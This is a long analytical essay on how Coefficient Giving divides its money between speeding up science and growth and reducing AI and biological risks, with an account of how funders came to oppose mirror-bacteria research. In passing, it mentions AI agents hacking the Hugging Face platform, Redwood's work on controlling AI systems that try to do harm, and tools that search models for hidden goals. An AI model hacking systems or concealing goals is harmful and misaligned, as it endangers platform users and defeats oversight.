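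Their best example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. No company or country had a reason to stop making CFCs on its own, so governments had to act together. Refrigeration continued with other chemicals, which supports the view that safety and progress are compatible. However, scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and a fairly small number of manufacturers could switch to substitutes. Neither is true of the worst risks from AI. Manufacturers had also introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants, so the example also shows how hard it is to tell in advance which technologies protect people.

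### Separate funds and a common bar

Even if the argument is right, a funder still has to decide how much to spend on each agenda. Coefficient Giving first divides its work among "worldviews", its term for broad positions on where philanthropy can do the most good. Berger and Oehlsen list three: speeding up growth in the most advanced economies, preventing global catastrophes, and improving the health and incomes of the world's poorest people. The third has historically received the most money.

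Coefficient Giving's cost-effectiveness bar is meant to make some of these choices comparable. In March 2025 the bar was about 2,100x, where 1x is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving a dollar to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100x, so to meet the bar a grant has to do about 21 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to some of the poorest people in the world.

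The bar can explain only part of the split between progress and safety, for two reasons. Coefficient Giving has published figures in these units for scientific research and housing, but apparently not for AI safety. Donors also restrict how it can use their money. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) warned that the distribution of grants was becoming a less accurate guide to what the leadership would choose if it were free to. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the funds in 2024 and, according to Coefficient Giving, over $200 million in 2025.

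### The Abundance and Growth Fund

The $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund shows how donors affect the split. Open Philanthropy said it would nearly triple its earlier commitments to housing and innovation policy. But other donors supplied half the money, so Good Ventures' spending in these areas rose only from about $15 million to $20 million a year. The fund is stronger evidence that Coefficient Giving could attract other donors to the acceleration agenda than that Good Ventures, its main donor, had changed priorities.

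The fund continues the older grants for housing reform and metascience. Coefficient Giving lists clean energy, clinical trials and the government's capacity to carry out its policies among its newer interests. The fund's grants pay for research, advocacy and movement building. The commitment lasts three years because political conditions can change quickly, and three years seemed long enough to see some early results.

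These subjects all involve slow or wasteful procedures. The Abundance and Growth Fund's *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth* calls such procedures "social technologies". A city's permit process, a drug regulator's approval procedure and a science agency's way of choosing proposals are all methods of organising people, and reformers can test and improve them like other technologies. People who benefit from the present arrangement often resist these reforms. For example, existing residents can vote against new housing, while the people who would move into it can't vote there yet.

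The 28 thoughts include a remark that when a technology has unintended effects, it is usually better to replace it than to give it up. They don't mention catastrophes. This fits the division of labour at Coefficient Giving, where other teams handle catastrophic risks, but it leaves the fund's staff with little public guidance on what to do when a reform might be dangerous.

### Why ordinary science funding fails the bar

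When Open Philanthropy announced the fund, a reader asked whether staff thought the fund was as cost-effective as their other work, and whether they had publicly argued for it. Others were already guessing at unstated motives, such as winning political goodwill or attracting new donors. One reader quoted Dustin Moskovitz as writing that he preferred to explain less because critics used any additional information to attack him.

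Berger replied that his staff used Clancy's figure of 70x for average spending on scientific research, which is a thirtieth of the bar. The innovation programme therefore looks for grants where each dollar does as much good as about $30 of ordinary research.

Leverage on this scale is possible because governments spend so much on science. Suppose a $1 million grant to a policy group has a 10% chance of making a $30 billion research budget 1% more effective for one year. That improvement would be worth $300 million of research, and a 10% chance of it is worth $30 million, so the grant just meets the required return. If the chance were 1%, the grant would do a tenth of the good required. Grantmakers have little evidence to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance.

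Another reader found it hard to see how a grant could be 30 times as effective as ordinary research. Berger agreed that this was a high bar and that scepticism was reasonable, but he thought some grants met it by paying for research on neglected diseases or by changing policy.

The case for housing is similar. Berger's staff valued one additional home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000, counting higher incomes, lower carbon emissions and some extra innovation. A grant passes if it leads to one new home for every $200. At that rate, the nearly $27 million that Open Philanthropy had given to housing reform by March 2025 would need to produce about 135,000 homes.

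New York's planning department expects 80,000 homes over 15 years from City of Yes, a zoning reform that Open New York, one of the grantees, helped pass. So the programme could plausibly reach 135,000 if its grantees deserve much of the credit for several large reforms, but not if most of those reforms would have passed anyway. Berger said the full report on the value of housing was unpublished and that he would look into releasing it.

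He gave a fuller answer than many foundations would have. He explained how much good a grant must do, but he didn't show that any particular grant had done that much.

Clancy's later work has the same gap. Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* estimates the value of raising US growth per person from 2% to 2.1% for a single year. Each American would gain about $90 a year for 25 years, worth $765 billion in total, and 1.8 days of life, worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion. Coefficient Giving's online calculator, *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), lets readers try a more detailed version, and the fund uses a similar but not identical method for its grants.

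If these dollars are roughly comparable with the ones used to set the bar, a $1 million grant would need only a 1 in 570 chance of causing that increase in growth to pass. This helps explain why the fund's staff are willing to make speculative grants, but they still have to judge for themselves whether a grant's chance of success is 1 in 570 or 1 in 5,700. Clancy's $1.2 trillion estimate also leaves out any losses from new dangers.

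### The 20% offset

Those dangers are hardest to ignore in metascience. Berger and Oehlsen accept that it could make engineered pandemics more likely. Their biosecurity team thinks the forecasts in Clancy's model badly underestimate the risk in the coming decades. Berger and Oehlsen find this view unusually plausible because of the team's expertise and evidence that became public after the forecasts.

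Coefficient Giving uses an offset, a share of a portfolio spent on reducing a risk that the rest of the portfolio may raise. About 20% of its metascience portfolio goes to work it calls "directionally positive (though not optimized)" for biosecurity. It believes this is enough for the portfolio as a whole to reduce biological risk.

Berger and Oehlsen don't explain how they arrived at 20%. The arithmetic below, which is not theirs, shows what would have to be true for that figure to be right.

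Suppose the portfolio is $10 million. Ordinary metascience gets $8 million, and each of those dollars raises the risk of a pandemic by an average amount *h*. The offset gets $2 million, and each of those dollars lowers the risk by *b*. The portfolio reduces risk only if 2*b* is greater than 8*h*, so each offset dollar must lower the risk by more than four times as much as each other dollar raises it. For an offset share *s*, the condition is:

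b/h > (1 − s)/s

Each offset dollar would have to be nine times as powerful as each of the other dollars if the offset were 10%, but only slightly more powerful if it were 50%.

A ratio of four may be easier to reach than it sounds, because much metascience has little to do with biology. If half of the ordinary grants are harmless, each offset dollar has to outweigh only two dollars of risky grants.

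The leverage these grants need makes the condition harder to meet. If a metascience dollar has the effect of $30 of ordinary research and speeds up dangerous research as much as useful research, it also carries the risk of $30 of ordinary research. Each offset dollar must then cancel the risk from four times that amount, or $120 of ordinary research.

Clancy's figures give a rough idea of how demanding this is. In his preferred version of the model, the danger of engineered pandemics lowers the return on a dollar of science by about 1x on the superforecasters' figures and 19x on the biosecurity experts'. Each offset dollar would have to prevent 120 times as much harm, or about 120x and 2,300x respectively. The first result is far below the usual bar of 2,100x, but the second is slightly above it. On the experts' figures, then, the offset grants would have to pass the bar on their biosecurity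 benefits alone, although the funder doesn't select them to be the best grants for biosecurity. These estimates leave out extinction, and the biosecurity team thinks the underlying forecasts are too low.

To find out whether 20% is enough, researchers would have to measure how much metascience grants speed up biology, how much that speedup adds to the risk, and how much the offset grants reduce it. They would also need to know whether the biosecurity team would have funded the same projects anyway, in which case the offset only changes which budget the money comes from. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published evidence on any of these points, so the 20% is best understood as a judgement by well-informed staff.

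It is also unclear why the money doesn't go to the biosecurity team, which could choose the most protective projects. One possible reason is that the fund's outside donors gave their money for growth and science. An offset within metascience can serve both purposes, but the donors may not have agreed to a transfer to another team.

The offset is small across the whole organisation. Even if the fund spent all of its planned $40 million a year on risky metascience, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2026 would be nearly four times as large. But Coefficient Giving would presumably make those grants anyway, so they aren't evidence that adding a metascience programme is safe.

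### The demand for differential development

In the same 2025 discussion, one reader critical of the fund doubted that speeding up science and technology in general was currently doing more good than harm, and wanted differential technological development instead. Berger discussed cost-effectiveness in his replies but did not address this objection.

Berger and Oehlsen give a partial answer in the later essay, where they quote Vitalik Buterin's view that people must choose the direction of technology because the pursuit of profit won't lead to a good one. They largely follow this in AI, where they leave general capabilities to companies and put most of their money into reducing risks. They also fund uses of AI that markets neglect, such as the work of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design. His laboratory uses AI to design vaccines and proteins that neutralise snake venom.

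In metascience, only the 20% offset follows the same principle. The fund could go further by trying reforms in fields such as vaccine research before extending them to fields with more potential for misuse. But reforms such as better peer review are valuable largely because they help every field, so limiting them to protective research would make it harder for them to meet the bar for funding.

Coefficient Giving's support for immigration advocacy is harder to defend. Berger and Oehlsen say they support advocacy for skilled immigration so that the United States and other productive democracies have access to the best AI talent. Some of those researchers will probably work on making AI more capable, which Berger and Oehlsen think markets already overfund. Their essay describes an offset for biological risk but doesn't describe one for this added work on AI capabilities.

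### How much money goes to each side

Coefficient Giving spends far more on safety than on the acceleration agenda, and the gap has grown quickly. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In September 2026, Oehlsen gave a broader count that also covers security and building up the field, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

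| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety only | $46 million | $157 million | not published |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | not yet open | about $40 million a year planned | about $40 million a year planned |
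| All giving | not comparable | over $1 billion | heading for $2 billion |

The $2 billion projection comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It may be too low, since Berger said in the same interview that spending so far in 2026 was already more than twice the previous year's. A large part of the total goes to neither progress nor safety. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) puts the commitments to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, at $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028.

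Single safety grants are now as large as a full year of spending by the Abundance and Growth Fund. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025. The laboratory works on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. In July 2026, after AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Oehlsen has since reported more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, without saying whether this includes the $36 million.

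The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods for making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment). That is more than the Abundance and Growth Fund's announced budget of $120 million over three years.

Coefficient Giving is also seeking founders for ambitious AI safety projects through *Project Tailwind*, which uses talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for referring a successful founder. The call compares AI to aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, while AI has only begun to develop such institutions. It doesn't give a budget.

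Berger and Oehlsen give three reasons for spending most of their AI money on risks, although they expect AI to turn out well on balance. The worst outcomes would be extremely bad, markets do little to prevent them, and Coefficient Giving is tiny compared with the AI industry. The last reason is especially strong because a few hundred million dollars would hardly change how fast companies improve AI, but it can pay for a large share of independent safety research.

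These reasons support a large safety budget, but they don't explain why it should grow about sixfold in two years. As recently as March 2026, Berger warned in his letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Oehlsen says the budget is growing because transformative AI may arrive sooner than she had expected, and because organisations that expand now will be ready to use the money she expects from new donors.

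Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations so that it can spend faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, to help start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, a slow decision could do more harm than an occasional bad grant. But as spending grows faster and investigations get shorter, it becomes harder to know whether the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as it would elsewhere. Outsiders can check the fund's housing grants against a price of $200 per home, but they have no comparable figure for a grant to Redwood or Resolution.

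## Policy groups paid to speed up progress and to make AI safe

Grants to policy groups are especially hard to judge when one group works for both agendas. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues for better science funding, easier immigration for skilled workers and faster construction, and it also publishes plans to protect people from the misuse of AI. It can argue credibly for both progress and safety, but not with every proposal, since some mainly reduce danger and others probably speed up AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, has taken money from philanthropic funders for AI safety policy and also from AI companies.

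### Who pays the two groups

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,215,000 for the Institute for Progress in October 2021, as it was starting. Three more grants added $9,341,660 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*. Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress* records that this second round began in March 2023 at $7.8 million. The later grants average about $3.1 million a year, and the Institute spent $3.6 million in 2024, according to the tax data in Grantable's *Institute for Progress*. If the Institute used the money evenly, Open Philanthropy paid for most of its work.

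Other early donors included the Collison brothers and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund gave $480,000, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*. On its *Team* page, the Institute for Progress also lists the Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says it doesn't accept gifts from corporations or foreign governments. The Institute works on metascience, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Nearly all its funding is unrestricted, so its staff can move to whichever issue looks most promising.

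The Foundation for American Innovation, which began in Silicon Valley in 2014 under another name, has received money for both AI safety and faster progress. Open Philanthropy gave it $552,500 in June 2023 for policy work "intended to improve AI safety", according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation*. A second grant of $423,500 followed in July 2024. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* describes it as an "exit grant", a final payment to help a group adjust to losing a funder. Berger and Oehlsen later named the Foundation among the progress-oriented think tanks that their innovation policy programme had supported.

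The Foundation has many other backers. Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists a $1.7 million grant in 2025 for a project on the federal government, which is more than the two safety grants combined. The Foundation for American Innovation's *About* page names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the venture capital firm a16z among its corporate supporters and event sponsors. The Foundation generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public. It therefore can't usefully be classed as for or against faster AI, and a donor is paying for the work of particular people there.

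### Visas for AI researchers

The Institute wants the United States to attract and keep exceptional people from abroad. If easier visas let AI companies hire more good researchers, their models will probably improve sooner. The effect is smaller worldwide than in the United States, because many of these people would have worked on AI anyway. If 100 researchers get visas and 70 would otherwise have done similar work at home, American AI gains 100 researchers, but the world gains only 30, plus whatever extra the other 70 achieve in better-equipped laboratories.

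Some of the newcomers would work on safety. A narrower reform, faster security clearances, would help safety without adding any researchers, because officials could hear from people who know the systems well. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute and helped to run it until 2026, writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that the government has no quick way to vet the foreign-born staff of AI companies, so many of the best researchers cannot join classified discussions of AI's dangers.

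These effects on pace and safety are inferences from how companies hire and how governments share secrets. A change to a visa rule is easier to document than what the people who benefited did afterwards.

### Power and permits for data centres

Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, supports the Institute's work on construction. Its *Institute for Progress* (2025) announced a planned grant for reforming federal permits and building more transmission lines, because slow reviews hold up clean energy. Giving Green credits the Institute with leading a broad coalition for permitting reform and helping to protect tax credits in the negotiations over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

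Those political activities are documented, but their effect on AI is inferred. The proposed reform does not favour any technology, and a new transmission line can supply a data centre as easily as a town. Watney writes that expertise in permits is critical for understanding what delays data centres.

Data centres may not need much help, though. Berger and Oehlsen report in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that companies spent over $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas argues that developers have little trouble building them, as quoted in a reply by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of the abundance movement. If Demsas is right, permitting reform has so far done little to speed up AI.

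Watney expects electricity, transmission and permits to become tighter limits as AI makes software and analysis cheaper. If they do, the same reform will speed up AI more in a few years than it does today. The direct benefit for safety is small, although American law does at least apply to data centres in the United States.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to slow AI in China. The Institute for Progress supports them to limit the Chinese government's influence on advanced AI, but warns that they cannot preserve America's lead forever. Its *Preparing for Launch* argues that controls would be a poor use of effort unless the United States used the extra time to steer AI in a better direction.

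With a two-year lead over China, American companies could spend six months on extra testing and still be ahead. But a law that restricts chip sales doesn't make them do that testing. If they kept racing each other instead, the law would slow China without making American AI any safer.

Some safety advocates support chip controls for a different reason. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that stronger controls and action against chip smuggling would improve America's bargaining position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. He thinks both parties probably have enough members who support these measures to pass them. He also considers it entirely possible that China is stealing trained models. Chip controls would not stop that, so America may also need better security at AI companies to keep its lead.

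The policy is in place, though Watney complains that the government accidentally left a loophole in its enforcement for months. It is much less certain how much extra time the controls have provided, or whether companies have used any of it for safety.

### Projects for science and security

In 2025 the Institute published *The Launch Sequence*, 16 proposals for things that the United States should build before advanced AI is widespread and that nobody would otherwise build fast enough. *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword, explains when speeding up defence is enough. It may be enough in cybersecurity, because an AI system that can find holes in software can also help to repair them. But a deadly virus could spread much faster than people could install equipment to clean the air. The Institute therefore also wants to limit access to some biological tools, for example by having companies that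 make DNA screen their orders and customers.

Several of the proposals have had results, according to a 2026 call for new ones from the Institute for Progress:

- Watney's plan for X-Labs, which would fund whole research organisations instead of separate projects, inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bill with support from both parties.
- A new philanthropic fund will buy the technical documents that biotechnology companies prepare for regulators, so that others can learn from them.
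- The author of a plan to remove a common class of security flaws from open-source software won grants to explore starting a nonprofit.

This is the Institute's own account, and it mostly shows that people adopted the ideas. It is too early to know whether the X-Labs will produce better science. If they do, they will speed up science in general, including work that could be dangerous.

In its 2026 call, the Institute also asks directly for safety projects, such as AI agents that look for hidden goals in other models. One of its security ideas is for training environments that teach AI systems to prove mathematically that software works as intended. Better proofs would protect power grids and hospitals, but an AI company could use the same environments to train a model that programs better, which could then help build the next model. Whether the environments help defense more than they advance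 capabilities depends partly on who uses them first.

### Coefficient Giving's rule for AI grants

Coefficient Giving's rule is to leave the development of AI capabilities to companies and spend most of its AI money on preventing the worst outcomes. It makes an exception for benefits that markets neglect, such as David Baker's work on vaccines for hepatitis C and syphilis, and it counts skilled immigration among them.

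The rule of leaving AI capabilities to companies lets the grantmaker avoid a question it has found hard to answer. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy grants, asked whether speeding up AI in general would be good or bad. Faster growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, but it would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

The Institute's proposals fit the rule to different degrees:

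| Proposal | Would companies pay for it anyway? | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Visas for AI researchers | Partly, since they want the recruits | Only if a lead for democracies counts as a benefit |
| Permits and transmission lines | Yes for data centres, less for the wider grid | Yes as energy policy, no as AI policy |
| Chip export controls | No, since chip makers lose sales | Yes, if companies use the extra time for safety |
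| Launch Sequence security projects | Some of them | Mostly, though a few may also improve capabilities |
| Launch Sequence science projects | Rarely | Yes, for much the same reason as Baker's vaccines |

Immigration grants fit badly with a funder's claim to leave the pace of AI to the market, because the likely employers of an AI researcher include some of the richest companies in the world. Berger and Oehlsen give a better reason for these grants, that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. But this is an argument for helping one side go faster, so a funder who accepts it can no longer say that it leaves the pace to the market.

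Open Philanthropy also weakened the rule by giving the Institute the $9.3 million for general support, under innovation policy. The same grant could therefore pay for work on export controls, visas and power lines. A funder can apply the rule to each project only if it restricts the money to that project. Open Philanthropy did this with the Foundation for American Innovation, although even a restricted grant can free the recipient's other money for other uses.

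### One director for AI policy and abundance

On 9 July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Watney would oversee its US AI policy grants, the Abundance and Growth Fund and its relations with government. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he takes over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, who helped recruit him. Muehlhauser's team keeps international policy and may still make some US grants for now.

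Watney supports combining the jobs because he thinks nearly every policy goal depends on government institutions that can make good decisions and carry them out. Officials who can respond quickly to a new biological threat are also more likely to run clinical trials well. His example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that assesses AI systems. He thinks it needs only about $84 million a year to do its job properly and lacks the money mostly because few politicians have made it a priority.

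He also makes two practical arguments. The first is that contacts made in one policy area can help in another, since a science bill may later need the support of a congressional aide who worked on visa reform. The second is that a failure in one area can undo work in another. For example, good technical standards may not help much if antitrust law makes AI companies afraid to cooperate on safety. Watney takes the catastrophic risks seriously and says he isn't at all confident that the world is on track to handle them.

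The main weakness in his case is that better institutions don't settle what to do when speed and safety conflict. An efficient permit office would approve a data centre sooner whether or not the company was ready to control the AI it planned to train there. Separate directors used to run the two programmes, so each could argue for one side. Now one person is responsible for both and may compromise without anyone having argued the other side.

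Watney and Clancy also have a conflict of interest. Watney now oversees the fund most likely to support the think tank he helped to found. Clancy, who leads that fund under him, was a senior fellow at the Institute when he got the job, according to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance and Growth Fund*. Both know the Institute's work better than most grantmakers could, but are poorly placed to judge it impartially. The July announcement praises the Institute's record without mentioning how Coefficient Giving will handle future grants to it.

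Watney himself warns that when one faction becomes too closely identified with an idea, its opponents start to define themselves against it. So if abundance becomes a partisan cause, AI safety could lose support because the two share a director. The shared contacts and knowledge are a good reason for the teams to work closely together, but they don't require one person to control both budgets. The arrangement would be easier to defend if someone outside Watney's team approved grants to the Institute.

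### The charge that these groups speed up AI

Some safety advocates object to the approach of building advanced AI while trying to make it safe. A post by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, describes a camp of safety advocates who want to race to superintelligence "safely". One reader who shared it concluded that most of the money and influence in effective altruism, the movement that shaped much of Coefficient Giving's thinking, was in that camp. On this view, a think tank that supports visas for AI researchers and a lead over China contributes to that race, whatever else it publishes.

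The Institute replies that delay also causes deaths. *Preparing for Launch* cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. It also argues that many safety proposals depend on brittle top-down controls, such as licences for all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It argues that dangerous abilities will spread despite these controls, so people need defences that still work afterwards.

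This reply is strong for vaccines and cyberdefence but weaker for visas and data centres, because a funder could speed up medicine without helping AI companies hire and build. The Institute would need to show that general progress in AI is the best way to get those vaccines, or that the United States would lose something more important by slowing down.

Critics on the left make a related complaint about the wider abundance movement. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, argues that the movement's ties to AI industry figures may attract money but hurt it politically. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the abundance agenda a convenient way for large AI companies to justify using more energy. Demsas's answer that developers don't need the movement's help is a good defence against the charge that the movement speeds up AI, but it doesn't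 address whether companies find the movement's arguments useful. Gyauch-Lewis replied that Demsas's point was compatible with the original article.

Opposing data centres isn't an obvious way to make AI safer either. Masley, a writer who is very worried about advanced AI but has defended data centres against environmental criticism, believes the backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI. He doubts that it will do much for safety by itself.

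### The charge that safety donors are taking over

Technology advocates worry about the opposite, that people who fear AI are buying influence over policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration told her that the attacks distracted from the public's own growing concern. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts that Coefficient Giving and similar groups will become very powerful when employees of AI companies sell their shares, which could release over $100 billion for philanthropy.

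The more specific charge is that safety donors are capturing the abundance movement. The Institute is the best evidence for it, since one safety-minded funder paid for most of its budget and then hired its co-founder. Yet the Institute criticised the safety movement's favourite policies, including licences for large models, and complained that they ignore the harm done by stalled progress. That is hard to reconcile with a takeover. A funder can still shape a movement by choosing which groups have the money to grow, even if it doesn't tell them what to write.

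In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks money for AI safety policy in Washington already goes to too few organisations with too narrow a range of tactics. He warns that a large and visible flow of money to them would provoke opposition, and wants donors to build a wider field first. More funders would also make the Institute less dependent on Coefficient Giving. The Foundation for American Innovation already has many and varied supporters, but several are companies with a direct interest in how the government regulates AI.

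## Funders who agreed not to pay for mirror bacteria

Clancy advised speeding up science in general but treating unusually dangerous fields differently. Some funders have done this with mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once worked towards making them, asked funders to announce that they would not support that goal. Several private funders have since refused to fund it, and in July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for it too.

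### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, for example, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that, in theory, it would behave just like a natural bacterium because its parts would still fit together.

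A mirror bacterium's molecules would not fit those of other living things, which is the source of the danger. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wasn't worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that he changed his mind when he considered what happens before the body makes antibodies. The cells that first detect and capture an invader use receptors that are themselves chiral, so they might never trigger an immune response.

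The same mismatch would probably protect a mirror bacterium from most antibiotics and from the viruses and microbes that kill natural bacteria. It could use fewer kinds of nutrients than natural bacteria can, which would limit its growth, but the scientists who warned about it think it could find enough to live on. In the worst case, it would cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could remove it from the environment.

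### Why public agencies paid for the work

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The group hoped to learn how cells work and perhaps how life began. They also hoped mirror microbes could make mirror-molecule drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly and is less likely to mount an immune reaction against.

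The NSF awarded two grants that year, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), their stated aim was "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union also supported mirror biology.

Chemists at Purdue University had warned in 1992, after a team made the first mirror-image protein, that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people followed up the warning, because such organisms seemed so far off. Chemists and cell biologists also knew little of each other's progress. Glass recalls that the 2019 meeting included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease, so the people who chose the project had the expertise to judge whether it could work but not what it might do outside a laboratory.

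### How the researchers changed their minds

Open Philanthropy had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019, the year of the NSF grants, the organization began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read, but he wasn't an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

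Relman couldn't find a mistake, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. He then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak and a larger group that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared in the 2019 NSF funding. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. Glass joined after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited him and went through the arguments on both sides. Glass told Ornes he started to feel ill as he realised where much of his work over 20 years might lead.

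The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. It recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. It also asked that "funders make clear that they will not support such work" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

Adamala and Glass did not give up their research goal lightly. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they acknowledged that many breakthroughs in their field depended on the freedom to pursue research wherever it led. People who give up their own research goal are more convincing than outsiders who ask them to, because they lose grants and prestige by doing so.

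### Who paid for the warning, and what funders have declared

Open Philanthropy funded the early research and contributed Wagstaff's time. In 2024, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds basic science, gave the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund (MBDF) $30,000 for scientists to discuss the threat (Sloan Foundation, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, 2024). MBDF is a nonprofit that some of the scientists helped to found. The Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor its staff received funding for their part.

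Funders have since gone different distances:

- The Sloan Foundation has announced that it won't finance research leading to a mirror microbe.
- Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, published "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms" in November 2025.
- Coefficient Giving helps to pay for the MBDF. Berger's 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving praises his biosecurity director, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for work on reducing the risk from mirror bacteria. That makes its view clear, though it is not a formal rule about grants.
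- UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- Wellcome, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had no specific policy when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, a forecasting question that closed in July 2026.

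The Sloan Foundation's refusal probably means the most, because the foundation supports closely related science, while a funder that never supported synthetic biology would give up nothing by making the same promise. Sloan's *University of Minnesota* (2025) records $551,442 for Build-A-Cell, a network of about 100 laboratories that make ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cells, with Adamala as the investigator. Sloan therefore had to decide which part of a field it already funded was too dangerous.

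### From a warning to a US funding ban

In 2025 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. They signed it at a conference on the future of biotechnology, held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The MBDF helped organise further meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

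The US National Academies held a workshop that the MBDF requested and paid for. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what the workshop's participants discussed, and is not a consensus report, in which a committee agrees on findings. The MBDF also provides the secretariat for a policy working group that the Carnegie Endowment is convening. A small group of donors has therefore paid for much of the discussion as well as some of the original research.

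This could make the agreement look broader than it is, but there is some independent support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's central biosafety committee independently examined the analysis and that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe oppose creating mirror bacteria. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms.

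In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. Four months later, the U.S. government, which had funded work towards mirror cells in 2019, prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote in its *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban.

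The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026. One of the hosts wrote afterwards in The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*) that there was still no binding global ban and no agreement on how much research towards a mirror bacterium should be off limits.

### Where to draw the line

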